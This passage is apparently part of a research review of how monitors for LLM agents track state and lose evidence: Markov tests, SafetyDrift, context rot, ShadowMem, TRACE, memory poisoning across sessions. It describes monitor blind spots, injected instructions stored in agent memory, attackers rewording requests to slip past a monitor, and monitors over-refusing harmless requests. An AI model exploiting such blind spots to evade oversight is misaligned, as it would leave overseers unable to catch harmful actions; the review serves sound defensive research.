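The usual approximation for G can be far off when each row has only five visits. Suppose three violations followed the five visits after a secret, and none followed the other five. G is then about 5.5, and the approximation gives about a 1 in 50 chance of a value that large. But if three violations fall at random on ten visits, the chance that all three land in the same row is 1 in 6.

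The problem gets worse with longer memories, because they divide the same data among more cases. *Exact test for Markov order* (Pethel and Hahs, 2013) avoids the approximation by generating artificial sequences. Each has the same first and last state as the observed sequence and the same number of every kind of transition, but is otherwise random. For one sequence of twelve zeros and ones, exactly 80 sequences meet these conditions. If the observed sequence depends on earlier states more than nearly all the artificial ones do, the extra memory is real.

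Pethel and Hahs then simulated processes with four states and a memory of four steps, and tested whether four steps were enough. A test at the 5% level should wrongly reject that hypothesis in 5% of trials. With 400 observations, the standard chi-squared approximation rejected it in 74% of trials and the exact test in 5%. When the process needed a fifth step, the exact test detected this in 99% of trials with 400 observations, but in only 44% with 200 and 3% with 100. A safety team that tests a rare state and finds no effect may therefore have too few runs.

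The choice of states also affects how much data there is for each one. When Singer and colleagues treated every web page as its own state, their methods favoured models that used at most one previous click, because the data were too sparse to support more. When they replaced the pages with topics, the best models used the previous two or three. An agent log with a separate state for every file name could also seem memoryless because its data are too sparse.

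With very large samples, by contrast, G can exceed the threshold even when the difference in violation rates is too small to matter. If violations follow 1.2% of 100,000 visits after a secret and 1.0% of 100,000 other visits, G is about 18, well above the threshold, but the difference may be too small to justify changing the monitor. So the designer should report the two probabilities along with G.

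The designer must also account for the number of tests. A team that tests one flag in each of 60 states at the 5% level has a 95% chance of at least one false alarm, if the tests are independent and none of the flags matters. Dividing the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.083%, brings that chance below 5%. The team can also search for promising facts in half of the runs and test only those facts in the other half.

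These calculations treat every visit as independent. If a confused agent returned to "compose email" 40 times in one run, its visits would count as 40 pieces of evidence when they are closer to one. Using one visit per run avoids this. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* resamples whole runs instead of single steps to estimate uncertainty.

### Mixed task types

Earlier steps can improve the forecast even if they have no influence on what follows. Suppose a violation follows 60% of emails in customer-service tasks and 2% of emails in programming tasks, whether or not the agent has read a secret. Suppose also that agents mostly read secrets in customer service, so 90 of the 100 visits after a secret come from there, compared with 10 of the other 100. Violations then follow about 54 of the visits after a secret and 8 of the others, and G is about 54. The test therefore rejects the Markov property,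 even though reading a secret doesn't change the violation rate within either task type.

Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, calls this spurious state dependence and explains it with urns. Each person has an urn with a different mix of red and black balls and repeatedly draws a ball and puts it back. Someone who has drawn many reds is more likely to draw red again, but only because the earlier draws indicate what is in that person's urn. In a second version, each red draw adds red balls to the urn, so past draws do change the chance of drawing red later.

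A monitor that only forecasts violations can use either kind of dependence, but the distinction matters when the operator wants to prevent them. In the example above, stopping the agent from reading secrets would not prevent any violations. The distinction also affects what the monitor should store. The task type is known from the start and never changes, so the monitor can store it once instead of keeping a record of past steps. Repeating the test separately for each task type shows whether storing the task type is enough.

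*Credit Rating Dynamics and Markov Mixture Models* (Frydman and Schuermann, 2004) compares a single Markov chain for American companies' credit ratings with a mixture of two chains, one for each of two groups of companies that move between ratings at different speeds. The mixture fitted better, with a likelihood-ratio statistic of 392. Among companies with the lowest rating, CCC, the chance of default within a year was 32% in one group and 67% in the other. Although each group follows a Markov chain, the mixture is not Markov, because a company's past ratings help to show which group it belongs to.

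### When there are too many values to count

A table of counts works if the state has only a few possible values, but a state that includes amounts, response times or a numerical summary of a message may never occur twice. In *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data*, Shi, Wan and colleagues (2020) replace the counts with two prediction models. The forward model predicts the next state from the present one, and the backward model predicts the previous state. The errors of the two models are unrelated if the process is Markov, so a correlation between them means that the past contains information about the future that the present state lacks.

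Let Sₜ be the state at time t, and Xₜ the state and action together. In its simplest form, the test checks whether

E[(e^(iμ·Sₜ₊₁) − φ(μ | Xₜ)) × (e^(iν·Xₜ₋₁) − ψ(ν | Xₜ))] = 0

where φ is the forward model's prediction and ψ the backward model's. The exponentials turn a long list of numbers into a single complex number, using weights μ and ν. With many different weights, the test can pick up differences in the whole distribution, such as its spread, as well as in its average.

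In their experiments, Shi and colleagues drew 100 random pairs of weights, compared steps up to ten apart, and took the largest discrepancy. They then simulated how large that discrepancy would be by chance. They trained the models on some runs and measured the errors on others. The equation holds if either model is right, so an error in one matters less.

To find out how much memory is needed, they start with one step and add another each time the test rejects the Markov property. They tried this on eight weeks of hourly data on blood sugar, meals, exercise and insulin from six people with diabetes. The p-values for one to four hours of memory were 0, 0, 0.001 and 0.068, so at the 1% level they stopped at four hours. Of the ten lengths they tried, four hours also produced the insulin policy with the best estimated results. But with a small sample, the test can fail to reject a memory that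 is too short, which ends the procedure too early.

If the test rejects every history length, the process probably has a hidden state. Shi and colleagues simulated a game in which a tiger sits behind one of two doors and the player hears it on the correct side 70% of the time. In nearly all settings, the test rejected the Markov property in well over half of the trials at the 10% level, even with several past sounds in the state. Once they added the tiger's true position, the rejection rate fell to about the level expected by chance. A monitor's designer would then do better to look for information missing from the state than to lengthen the window.

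The test assumes that the agent chooses its actions from the current state alone. An LLM agent rereads its earlier context, so the test may reject the Markov assumption because of that context, even if the tools' responses depend only on the current state and the action. In that case, the state still lacks information that a monitor needs to forecast the agent's next step.

### Comparing detection at the same false-positive rate

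A fact can improve predictions without changing any of the monitor's decisions. To test for this, the designer builds the monitor twice, with and without the extra memory, and sets each alarm threshold on separate runs so that both versions flag the same share of safe runs. The designer then compares both versions on the same test runs. The false-positive rates must be equal because a monitor that flags more runs of every kind also catches more violations.

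The runs on which the two versions agree don't help show which is better. If the version with more memory catches six violating runs that the other misses, and misses none that the other catches, a result this lopsided would occur by chance about 3% of the time, or 6% with five such runs. A small test set can therefore reveal only large differences.

### Memory in SafetyDrift

Dhodapkar and Pishori tested their monitor's state for both prediction and detection. They had Claude Sonnet do 40 tasks in a simulated environment, which produced 357 runs averaging 8.3 steps. The monitor records one of five levels of data exposure, one of four kinds of tool and one of three degrees of reversibility, which gives 60 possible states. Twelve rules sort these states into five risk levels, from "safe" to "violated", and a Markov chain predicts how runs move between the levels.

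With one step of memory, the model predicted the next state with 75.3% accuracy. Two steps raised this to 81.6% and three to 83.6%. A chi-squared test rejected the Markov property (p < 0.001). Dhodapkar and Pishori kept the one-step model because the gains were modest and it needs only one lookup per step. They also built a monitor that used both the previous and current levels. On 72 test runs, this monitor and the one-step version each caught 94.7% of violating runs and flagged 11.8% of safe ones.

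The accuracy figures are a poor measure of how well the models predict violations. In the published table of transition probabilities, the most likely next level is always the current one. A one-step model that picks the most likely level therefore always predicts "no change" and never predicts a violation before it happens. Removing data exposure from the record raised accuracy from 74.0% to 80.9%, although no rule about leaks can work without it. A better test would score each model on how well it forecasts violations.

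The detection test had almost no room to show an improvement. The one-step monitor already caught 36 of the 38 violating runs, so even a perfect monitor could have caught only two more.

The result also isn't evidence for per-step monitors, because the record already contains history. "Most sensitive data so far" and "most powerful tool so far" summarise every earlier step, so the experiment compared one summary of the past with two successive summaries.

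Dhodapkar and Pishori also tested a keyword filter and two versions of a judge based on Claude Haiku, a smaller model.

| Monitor | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword filter | 44.7% | 55.9% |
| Judge, current action only | 52.6% | 38.2% |
| Judge, three most recent actions | 57.9% | 47.1% |
| SafetyDrift, current record | 94.7% | 11.8% |
| SafetyDrift, current and previous record | 94.7% | 11.8% |

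With the three-action window, the judge flagged two more violating runs and three more safe ones. Dhodapkar and Pishori conclude that giving the judge more of the run made it more likely to flag the run, but no better at telling violating runs from safe ones. They may be right, but the comparison doesn't show whether the window helped or hurt, because the false-positive rates differ and the numbers are small.

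The judges were also at a disadvantage because the violation labels come from the same record that SafetyDrift uses, which doesn't show what an email contained. If an agent removed the customer data before sending its summary, the run could still count as a violation, and a judge that correctly let it pass would be marked wrong. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that labeling runs this way may have inflated the violation rate for communication tasks.

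Their paper also reports that every agent will eventually violate safety if left unsupervised for long enough. This follows from the model's design, in which a run can't leave the "violated" level or return to a lower risk level, and has some chance of moving up from every level. At the "critical" level, for example, the chance of a violation is 7% per step, or 99.9% within 100 steps. The model has no state for finishing the task. If a critical run also had a 20% chance of finishing safely at each step, the chance of an eventual violation would be 0.07 / 0.27, or about 26%. The chains in *Measuring the Unmeasurable* have separate end states for success and failure, so failure isn't inevitable there. Dhodapkar and Pishori themselves say that the probability of a violation within the expected length of a task matters in practice, rather than the eventual probability.

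### A rule that reads no steps

The task type predicts almost everything in this data set, as the paper's own table shows.

| Task type | Runs | Violating runs | Safe runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and communication | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Data handling | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| System administration | 90 | 4 | 86 |
| Code debugging | 67 | 2 | 65 |

A rule that flags every data-handling and communication task before the agent has done anything would catch 180 of the 186 violating runs (96.8%) and flag 20 of the 171 safe ones (11.7%). SafetyDrift's figures are 94.7% and 11.8%. The rule's figures were calculated for this report from all 357 runs and don't appear in the paper, whereas SafetyDrift's come from the 72 test runs.

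The rule would probably do about as well on the test runs, because Dhodapkar and Pishori selected them to preserve the mix of task types and violations. If the test set contains a fifth of each large group, the rule would flag 36 of the 38 violating runs and 4 of the 34 safe ones, which is exactly SafetyDrift's score.

The monitor may have been following much the same rule. It uses a separate model for each task type. In data handling, it forecasts a 56–67% chance of a violation within five steps from every risk level, while in the two technical categories the forecast is always below 5%. At the alarm threshold of about 40–50% that Dhodapkar and Pishori recommend, the monitor would flag every data-handling run, whatever the agent did, and would never flag a technical one.

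These detection figures don't show that tracking the agent's steps improved on knowing its task. Data handling is the best place to look for an improvement, because it is the only category with a substantial number of both safe and violating runs, but a proportional share of the test set would include only about four safe runs. SafetyDrift's record might still help to decide when to step in, and an operator can't simply block every communication task.

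## How language-model monitors lose evidence in long records

A monitor can miss the decisive fact even when it is in the input, because language models get worse at picking out relevant steps as the text grows. Hong, Troynikov and Huber (2025), in *Context Rot*, found that performance fell with length even in tasks as simple as copying out a series of repeated words. Xu's length test showed that how much a model's performance drops is hard to predict from its results on short texts.

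Suppose the agent in the running example opens the confidential file at step 3 and sends the email at step 500. The transcript still contains the line about the file, but the monitor catches the leak only if it connects that line to the email.

### Harmful actions in very long transcripts

Transcripts of coding agents often exceed 500,000 tokens, but earlier benchmarks for monitors rarely went beyond 100,000. In *Classifier Context Rot* (May 2026), Martin and Roger built longer transcripts in two ways. For the first test, they added a harmful command to one of the agent's shell calls in a real, harmless Claude Code session. The command either sent the user's data to an outside address or downloaded a script and ran it. For the second, they took a transcript of an agent disabling a firewall, from the benchmark MonitorBench, and added harmless Claude Code sessions before it or both before and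 after it.

Martin and Roger used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as monitors. Each model had to classify whole transcripts by whether they contained a harmful action. The instructions were similar to the ones Anthropic uses for offline monitoring, and they adjusted the wording for each model until it flagged fewer than 2% of clean transcripts.

After 800,000 tokens of harmless activity, the models missed the harmful actions from MonitorBench 2 to 30 times as often as in the original transcripts. These ratios don't show what share of the actions the models missed. A miss rate that rises from 2% to 60% gives a ratio of 30, while one that rises from 40% to 80% gives a ratio of only 2. In the other test, each of the three models missed some of the added commands in the longer transcripts, although these commands were obvious in short ones.

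Martin and Roger did not measure false-positive rates precisely, so they trust comparisons of one model across transcript lengths more than comparisons between models. Even within one model, some of the extra misses could occur because the model is less likely to flag anything in a long transcript.

Actions in the middle of a transcript were the hardest to detect. With 500,000 harmless tokens before the MonitorBench transcript and 100,000 after it, the detection rate fell to 5% for a monitor that answered without reasoning. Opus 4.6's detection rate fell much less when it could reason before answering.

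Every harmful action in these tests took up a short stretch of the transcript, whereas the evidence in the running example is spread over several steps that each look harmless. Martin and Roger suggest that such cases could be even harder to detect, but they didn't test any. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, whose miss rates could be quite different.

### Reasoning, frequent checks, reminders and training

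Martin and Roger tried four remedies. One was to let the monitor reason for longer, which usually raised the detection rate. But Opus 4.6 didn't reason for longer even when allowed to, and the larger allowance didn't help GPT-5.4 when the harmless text came before the MonitorBench transcript.

Checking more often also helped. If the monitor reads the transcript after every action, or every few actions, a harmful action is near the end of the text at least once, whereas in a single review after the run most actions are far from the end. The drawback of frequent checks is that the monitor rereads the history many times.

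Frequent checks may help less with the leak. With them, the email comes at the end of the text, but the line about the confidential file is still hundreds of steps earlier, and the email looks harmless without that line.

The third remedy was to insert a reminder after every tool call, telling the monitor to look for harmful actions. This helped it find the obvious added commands, but not the subtler MonitorBench actions with 300,000 harmless tokens both before and after them.

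Finally, Martin and Roger fine-tuned an older model, GPT-4.1, on texts of 65,000 tokens. Training on real transcripts with artificial one-line attacks greatly improved its results on the first test, which closely resembled the training data, but produced no statistically significant gain on the second. The model had probably learned to notice out-of-place shell commands, which is only a small part of what a monitor has to do. They also trained it to find transactions that lacked a required approval in invented company logs. This slightly improved its results on the first test and worsened them on the second.

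### Suspicion without discrimination

Long records can also make a monitor treat everything as suspicious. *Paranoid Monitors* (Yang, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) used a simulated task in which an agent reads a user's emails to find out what she owes her friends, and then pays them. Extra email and file searches padded the runs until the longest exceeded 50,000 tokens.

In each harmful run, the agent paid an address with one letter changed, paid the wrong person for a named role, split a forbidden transfer into smaller ones, or spent money from a category the user had excluded. Yang and colleagues paired each harmful run with a harmless one that was otherwise almost the same.

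The monitors scored each run from 1 (not suspicious) to 5. In runs of more than 50,000 tokens, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the harmful and harmless runs nearly the same average score. In the wrong-person and excluded-category cases, it did not separate them well even in short runs.

The same weakness can produce both this result and Martin and Roger's, though the two may look like opposites. Martin and Roger set up their monitors to flag very few clean transcripts, so the errors appeared as misses. Yang and colleagues set no such limit, so harmless runs could also receive high scores.

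The proposed remedy splits the work between two calls to a language model. The first reads the whole transcript and writes a ledger, a neutral list of the relevant facts. The second receives only the ledger and scores the run. With this method, the average scores of harmful and harmless runs differed by more than 1.5 points for most of the four violations, even in the longest runs.

Yang and colleagues wrote separate instructions for each kind of violation, though, telling the first model which facts to extract. The ordinary monitor had only a general instruction to look for concerning behaviour. Some of the gain may therefore come from telling the model what to look for, which also closed much of the gap in Xu's experiments. Claude Haiku 3.5, the weakest of the seven models Yang and colleagues tested, gained little on the harder violations.

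When Claude Haiku 4.5 judged runs with split transfers directly, it refused in 80–100% of cases, often because it wrongly treated the question as a request to help with money laundering. Listing the payments in neutral wording didn't trigger this refusal, but a list of three payments sometimes looked so ordinary that the second model gave it a low score.

### A security memory updated at each step

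The model that writes the ledger still has to read the whole transcript. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory*, avoid this with ShadowMem, a monitor that keeps a short written note on security. Before each action, a memory manager M rewrites the note m from its previous version and the latest completed step s. A judge J then reads only the new note and the proposed action a, and decides whether the action may run:

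mₜ = M(mₜ₋₁, sₜ₋₁)

verdictₜ = J(aₜ | mₜ)

The note is a compact state, like the flags and counters a designer writes by hand, except that a language model selects what to store. If the note stays short, the total number of tokens the monitor reads grows linearly with the length of the run rather than quadratically.

In one example, a malicious user asks the agent to find a strategy document, look up a contact and email him the document. The manager first notes that the document is confidential and then that the contact works for another company. The judge allows the two searches and blocks the email.

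A small model, Qwen3-4B, acts as both judge and manager, with different instructions for each role. In training, the judge gets a reward for each correct verdict. The manager gets a reward for correct verdicts at both the current step and later steps, because a fact may matter only several steps after it appears. The reward for a verdict k steps ahead is multiplied by γᵏ, where γ is 0.25 by default, so a verdict ten steps ahead counts about a millionth as much as the current one.

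With that setting, training barely rewards the manager for keeping a fact that won't matter until ten steps later, although its instructions may still lead it to keep the fact. Raising γ to 0.99 made the results worse, which Wang and colleagues attribute to noise in the training signal.

The ShadowMem tests used attacks in which a malicious user requests a chain of tool calls that each look harmless. The agent was GPT-5.1, and all the monitors in the table used Qwen3-4B.

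| Monitor | Successful attacks | Harmless tasks completed | Extra tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | – |
| Trained judge that reads the whole run | 16.7% | 77.8% | 12,900 |
| ShadowMem without training | 0% | 0% | 7,300 |
| ShadowMem with only the judge trained | 12.5% | 88.9% | 6,700 |
| ShadowMem with both parts trained | 8.3% | 94.4% | 7,000 |

Without training, ShadowMem blocked everything, including every attack. With training, it did better than the judge that read the whole run and used about half as many tokens. But the test was small. The attack rates are all multiples of 1/24, which suggests 24 attacks, so the difference between 16.7% and 8.3% would be two attacks. The attacks were also short, averaging 3.4 turns with a maximum of 24.

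In a second test, the attacker planted instructions in web pages and messages that the agent would read. Without a monitor, the most persistent of these attacks succeeded in 93–98% of cases, depending on the agent. With ShadowMem, none succeeded, and the share of harmless tasks that the agents completed fell by at most 2.7 percentage points.

The note can also become too short. Training penalises notes longer than 2,500 characters. When Wang and colleagues doubled the penalty, the success rate of the tool-chain attacks rose from 8.3% to 20.8%, because the manager dropped facts that the judge needed.

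A note can also contain a false claim. In the hardest test, the attacker could read the note and the judge's reasons, and used a strong coding agent to rewrite its requests. A quarter of these attacks succeeded. In the example Wang and colleagues describe, the manager accepted an innocent explanation that nothing in the run could confirm or refute.

### A learned summary beside the transcript

A monitor that keeps a running note must choose what to keep before it knows what will matter. In *TRACE* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the monitor chooses after it has seen the whole run. A language model called the compressor reads the run followed by 16 special tokens, and its internal representations of those tokens, which are lists of numbers rather than words, become the summary.

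A second copy of the model, the reader, then receives the entire run followed by the summary and estimates the probability that the run is unsafe. Hong and colleagues keep the raw run in the input because any summary loses details. Training uses a single label per run, safe or unsafe, and changes only the reader's final classification layer, the 16 tokens and a small add-on to the compressor.

TRACE doesn't reduce the computation needed to read a run, because both models process all of it. In a speed test, TRACE took 183 milliseconds per case and used 31.9 gigabytes of memory, compared with 167 milliseconds and 16.8 gigabytes for a shadow-memory monitor. To judge every action before it runs, TRACE would have to compress the history again at each step. Hong and colleagues leave a version that updates its summary during the run to future work.

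The comparisons include the shadow-memory monitor ShadowMem under its earlier name, MAGE. One comparison uses LongSafety, a benchmark of long texts with safety problems. As the texts grew to more than 8,000 words, the benchmark's own score, the safety rate, fell from about 78% to 55% for MAGE and from about 79% to 76% for TRACE.

These figures come from TRACE's own developers, who gave MAGE a memory of 512 tokens. The longest texts, at 8,000 words or about 11,000 tokens, were also far shorter than Martin and Roger's transcripts.

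The order of the text also matters. Hong and colleagues followed the benchmark's procedure of sorting paragraphs from most to least relevant, so the text added at the end of longer versions is less and less relevant. This order is difficult for a running note because the important facts come first and every later update could lose them. In a real run, the evidence can appear anywhere.

Hong and colleagues also sorted LongSafety cases by where the evidence lay. The table shows the share that each monitor classified correctly.

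| Evidence in the text | MAGE | TRACE |
|---|---|---|
| At most three telling passages in a long harmless text | 61.3% | 70.1% |
| An early clue and a consequence at least four turns later | 51.8% | 71.2% |
| Passages that are harmful only in combination | 49.6% | 69.5% |

TRACE's lead was about twice as large when the monitor had to connect distant or separately harmless passages. One would expect this if a running note drops early facts before they become important. But TRACE still missed almost 40% of the unsafe cases in each group.

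With Qwen3-8B as the underlying model, TRACE was 91.6% accurate on ASSEBench, compared with 83.1% for MAGE. On the other two benchmarks of agent behaviour, TRACE led by only about one percentage point. One of those, R-Judge, averages only two or three turns per run, so there is little history to lose.

To check whether the reader uses the summary, Hong and colleagues replaced it with the summary of a different run that had the same label and a similar length. Accuracy on one benchmark fell from 92.1% to 82.5%. The summary therefore helps by providing information about the particular run, not only by making the reader more alert in general.

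One run that TRACE wrongly classified as safe resembles the leak in the running example. A user asked the agent to read an email. The email contained an instruction to send the user's flight details to another address, and the agent sent them. A record of where data came from and where it went would have exposed the leak. People can't read TRACE's summary, so an operator can't check what it left out.

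### A risk score from a model's internal representations

*TRACES* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a separate system despite its similar name. An observer model processes the run, and TRACES records the model's internal representation at each of the agent's actions. It compares each representation with eight patterns learned from earlier runs instead of asking a language model for a verdict.

A small recurrent network then keeps a state of 256 numbers, which it updates at each action using their old values, the new representation and the change since the previous action. It uses this state to calculate a risk score, which estimates the probability that the whole run will turn out to be unsafe.

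Li and colleagues had labels only for whole runs. They trained the network to give a low score at every step of a safe run. For unsafe runs, they gave more weight to later steps, because the first few may contain no sign of danger.

In the early-warning test, each monitor scored the first 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of every run. The measure at each point was how often a randomly chosen unsafe run scored higher than a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing would give 50%. On ATBench, a benchmark whose runs average nine turns, the best competing monitor averaged 62.9% across the four points and TRACES averaged 82.2%.

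A good ranking doesn't guarantee that alarms come early. A version of TRACES with Llama 3.1 8B as the observer scored 77.9% on the same measure, but it flagged only 41.4% of the unsafe runs before their last step. Of its early alarms, 75.9% were correct. The test set had about 100 unsafe and 100 safe runs, so this means about 41 correct early alarms and 13 false ones.

Li and colleagues also tested a version without the recurrent network. It scored every step separately and combined the highest scores. On ATBench, it detected 61.6% of unsafe runs, compared with 91.9% with the network, but it also raised fewer false early alarms, so these detection rates aren't directly comparable. The ranking measure, which doesn't depend on an alarm threshold, fell only from 77.9% to 76.1%. On another benchmark, ASSE-Safety, it fell from 80.3% to 64.9%, so the benefit of tracking the course of a run depends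 on the runs being monitored.

Some of the learned patterns may be specific to the benchmark. For the pattern most closely linked to danger, 96.7% of the strongest matches came from unsafe runs. In these matches, a tool typically returned an irrelevant web page and the agent carried on anyway. This carelessness would be a poor sign of danger in most workplaces. When Li and colleagues trained TRACES on ATBench and tested it on ASSE-Security, the ranking measure was 69.7%, compared with 96.9% after training on ASSE-Security itself. An operator would therefore need to test such a score on the kind of work their agent does.

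None of these experiments used transcripts as long as those in which Martin and Roger found the problem. ShadowMem's longest attack had 24 turns, TRACE took at most 32,000 tokens of input, and the benchmarks for TRACES average five to nine turns. The three designs are plausible remedies for transcripts of 800,000 tokens, but nobody has shown that they work at that length.

### When a summary drops "unverified"

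A summary can keep a claim but lose the words that show how far to trust it. Hu's *Silence Is Endorsement* (July 2026) studied this with 40 actions that are acceptable only if someone has authorised them, such as giving a contractor access to a company dashboard. The monitor received the request with a short note, which read either "(UNVERIFIED) Planner-Agent asserts that this action is authorized" or just "this action is authorized".

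| Monitor | Approved with the full note | Approved with the bare claim | Approved with "VERIFIED" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5% | 60% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 9% | 98% | 98% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 6% | 99% | 100% |

These four monitors treated the bare claim almost exactly like a verified one. The warning had little effect on the others even when it was present. Mistral 7B, for example, approved every action whether or not the note included the word "unverified". All the monitors were small or inexpensive models, and stronger ones might make these errors less often.

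Hu then checked how often ordinary processing removes the warning. Summarisers turned the claim into a plain fact in 10–13% of cases, and models that compressed a note for storage in an agent's memory did so in 36–90% of cases, depending on the model. They cut the warning while shortening the text, without being told to hide anything.

Hu tested the effect on decisions by passing the full note through a summariser and a memory compressor before the monitor read it. The test also included 16 harmless requests that a monitor should always approve.

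| Monitor | Risky actions approved, before and after | Harmless requests refused, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5% → 81% | 57% → 0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4% → 67% | 47% → 0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0% → 57% | 100% → 0% |

The last column qualifies this result. With the warning in place, Qwen2.5 14B refused every request, including the harmless ones. Average balanced accuracy across the three monitors was about 65% before the note was shortened and 66% afterwards. So the warning had mostly made the monitors more cautious in general, and losing it made them more permissive. That is still a serious change for an operator who cares more about unauthorised actions than about unnecessary refusals.

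When Hu replaced the first summariser with a more faithful one, some wording about verification survived in 98% of cases instead of 59%, but the monitors still approved 43–48% of the risky actions. A typical summary said that the action "is authorized and within policy" and mentioned only at the end that verification was not available, and the monitor no longer applied that caveat to the claim.

Telling the monitor to reject unverified authorisation removed the effect of the missing label in Qwen2.5 7B and 14B, but increased it in the 1.5B version. With the same instruction, Llama 3.1 8B began to refuse almost all harmless requests, even when the note described the authorisation as verified.

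A ledger or a ShadowMem note could also lose such a label, because one call to a language model writes the text and another call to the model has to interpret it.

Hu recommends storing the verification status as a separate field attached to the claim, so that no summariser can rewrite it, but has not built such a system. In the running example, the record could contain a field called "release approved" with the values "no", "claimed" and "verified". A message from the agent could change it to "claimed", but only the company's approval system could change it to "verified". The monitor would check this field before allowing the email, regardless of the rest of the summary.

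## Agents that keep memory between runs

A monitor's flags, counters and notes normally start each run empty. This works if the agent also starts with no memory of earlier runs, but many agents now begin by reading files, notes and task lists from those runs.

Suppose the leak in the running example takes two days. On Monday, the agent summarises a confidential file, saves the summary as summary.txt, and the run ends. On Tuesday, a new run emails summary.txt to an outside address. A monitor that reads every step of Tuesday's run gets the same input as it would if the agent had summarised a press release on Monday. The monitor's flag for confidential reads reset to "no" when Monday's run ended. Judging the email correctly now requires history from both runs.

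### What carries over

Anthropic, quoted in VentureBeat, writes that each new session of a long-running agent "begins with no memory of what came before". Developers use files to carry information from one session to the next. In an experiment Anthropic describes, one agent turned a product specification into a task list. A coding agent then built the features one at a time and left files for the next session.

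Azarafrooz (2026), in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, points out that anything that outlasts a session, such as a database row, a file in a shared folder or a job in a queue, can carry information into later sessions. Often nothing records where the information came from, as with summary.txt. The guardrails Azarafrooz describes check each message or session separately.

One possible remedy is to read the logs of all sessions together, but this did poorly in Azarafrooz's test of 26 simulated attacks. Each attack was spread over many sessions, and a language model had reworded the messages to make individual sessions look like authorised work. A judge that read each session separately caught 14 attacks, and one that read the complete log caught 13. The same model caught 19 when it read at most 50 messages selected by a ranking program. Azarafrooz treats these results as showing only the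 direction of the differences, since the test was small and used a single family of models.

### Instructions that outlast their source

An agent that reads a web page or a shared document may store an instruction from it as if it were a user's preference. *MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an imported note that names the wrong company as the recipient of an expense payment. The agent stores this as a rule. After somebody removes the note, a later run still produces an otherwise complete expense summary that names the wrong company.

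The experiments covered two agent systems, OpenClaw and Claude Code, each with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Once an agent had stored an instruction from outside content, a later run followed it in 59–76% of cases, depending on the agent system and model. In 56% of cases on average, the later run followed the instruction, completed its task and showed no unusual behaviour such as looping. A monitor that checked only for unusual behaviour in the later run would have missed these cases.

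These rates don't show how often an attack would succeed in ordinary use, because the first task explicitly asked the agent to adopt a working convention and the rates leave out cases where the instruction never reached the agent's memory. A smaller test with a newer model, Claude Haiku 5.5, counted all cases and carried over only the agent's memory between runs. After the agent had visited a web page with an instruction to favour one seller, a later run favoured that seller in 40% of cases if the instruction was in an image and 42.5% if it was in text, compared with 2.5% after a clean page.

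In each of the two groups with an instruction, six of the later runs followed it even though the researchers' check had found no such rule in the agent's memory. An operator who inspects only the stored notes could therefore miss some of the instruction's influence.

The effect weakens but persists when the agent does unrelated work between the first task and the last. In another test with Claude Code, Wang, Feng and colleagues inserted four ordinary runs between the two. Among the cases where the agent had initially stored the rule, the share in which it followed the rule fell from 70% to 60% with GPT-5 and from 62.5% to 50% with Gemini. *PerMIT* (2026) concludes from research on such attacks that defences limited to a single turn are insufficient, and argues for guarantees that cover a memory's whole lifetime.

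### Violations without an attacker

Ordinary memories can cause harm too. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu et al., 2026) describes a medical practice's assistant that has stored notes on one patient's diabetes treatment. When a second patient asks about diabetes medication, the assistant retrieves those notes and copies details from them into its reply.

To test whether memory causes violations, Al-Tawaha and colleagues kept the questions fixed and varied only the memory. After every 200 interactions, they froze the agent's memory and asked the same 40 questions. They counted a violation only if the agent committed it with memory but not without, and if they could trace the offending content to something stored. Counting violations over time would not have isolated the effect of memory. On a mailbox from Enron, an energy company then close to collapse, violations accumulated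 for agents with and without memory because the emails were becoming more sensitive.

With memory systems that searched widely through old entries, the violation rate rose to about 30–50% in two simulated workplaces. With a system that favoured recent entries, it mostly stayed between 10% and 20%. These rates are high because the researchers chose questions that had already caused a violation in a pilot. With randomly chosen questions, the rates were lower but followed the same upward trend.

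Systems that summarised their memories tended to do worse. One merged two employees' severance payments, £15,000 and £25,000, into a range for European staff. The agent then told a third employee to expect £20,000, a figure in neither of the original emails.

The agent has to retrieve a memory before it can misuse it, so a monitor can intervene before the agent answers. The researchers' monitor compared the people and details in the question with those in the retrieved memories. It caught 97–98% of violations, but judging by its published scores, roughly half of its alarms were false in the medical practice and 60% in the university office. False alarms do less harm here than blocking an action would, because the agent can often answer without the suspicious memory.

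### A limit for monitors that see only the runs

In *Safety Does Not Compose*, Wu, Jia and colleagues (2026) study agents that work towards one goal through a long series of unsupervised runs, with monitors that reset after each run. If every run has at least a 5% chance of a harmful action, whatever happened before, the chance of a harmful action somewhere in 14 runs is at least 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51%. But Wu and colleagues warn that the chance per run need not stay constant, since a fixed filter blocks the same input on every retry. In one of their tests, attacks on a defence that reset after each run succeeded in 2.9% of five-run series and in 6.2% of both ten-run and 20-run series.

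Their main theorem doesn't depend on a constant chance. Let Vᵢ be everything the monitor sees in run i, including any memory that the agent recalls. Assume that the whole sequence V₁, …, V_N has the same distribution in harmful series as in benign ones. Then, counted per series,

detection rate = false-positive rate

This is the total-variation bound applied to a series of runs, with a distance of zero. To catch 90% of harmful series, the monitor would also have to flag 90% of benign ones.

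The argument depends on this assumption, and resetting the monitor doesn't make it true. A recalled note may contain the evidence that the monitor no longer stores. For example, if Tuesday's agent opens a note that reads "summary.txt comes from the confidential folder", a monitor with no memory can still stop the email. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this limit and don't claim that the assumption holds in their own test, which splits harmful content across several runs.

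Under the theorem's assumption, a monitor that stored every observation from every run would do no better, because the stored observations would also have the same distribution in harmful and benign series. The theorem therefore does not show that forgetting is the problem. The monitor needs evidence from outside those observations. The second half of the theorem is that a monitor makes no mistakes if it uses a known check on such evidence that succeeds in every harmful series and in no benign one. To prevent the harm, the monitor also has to run the check before the agent acts.

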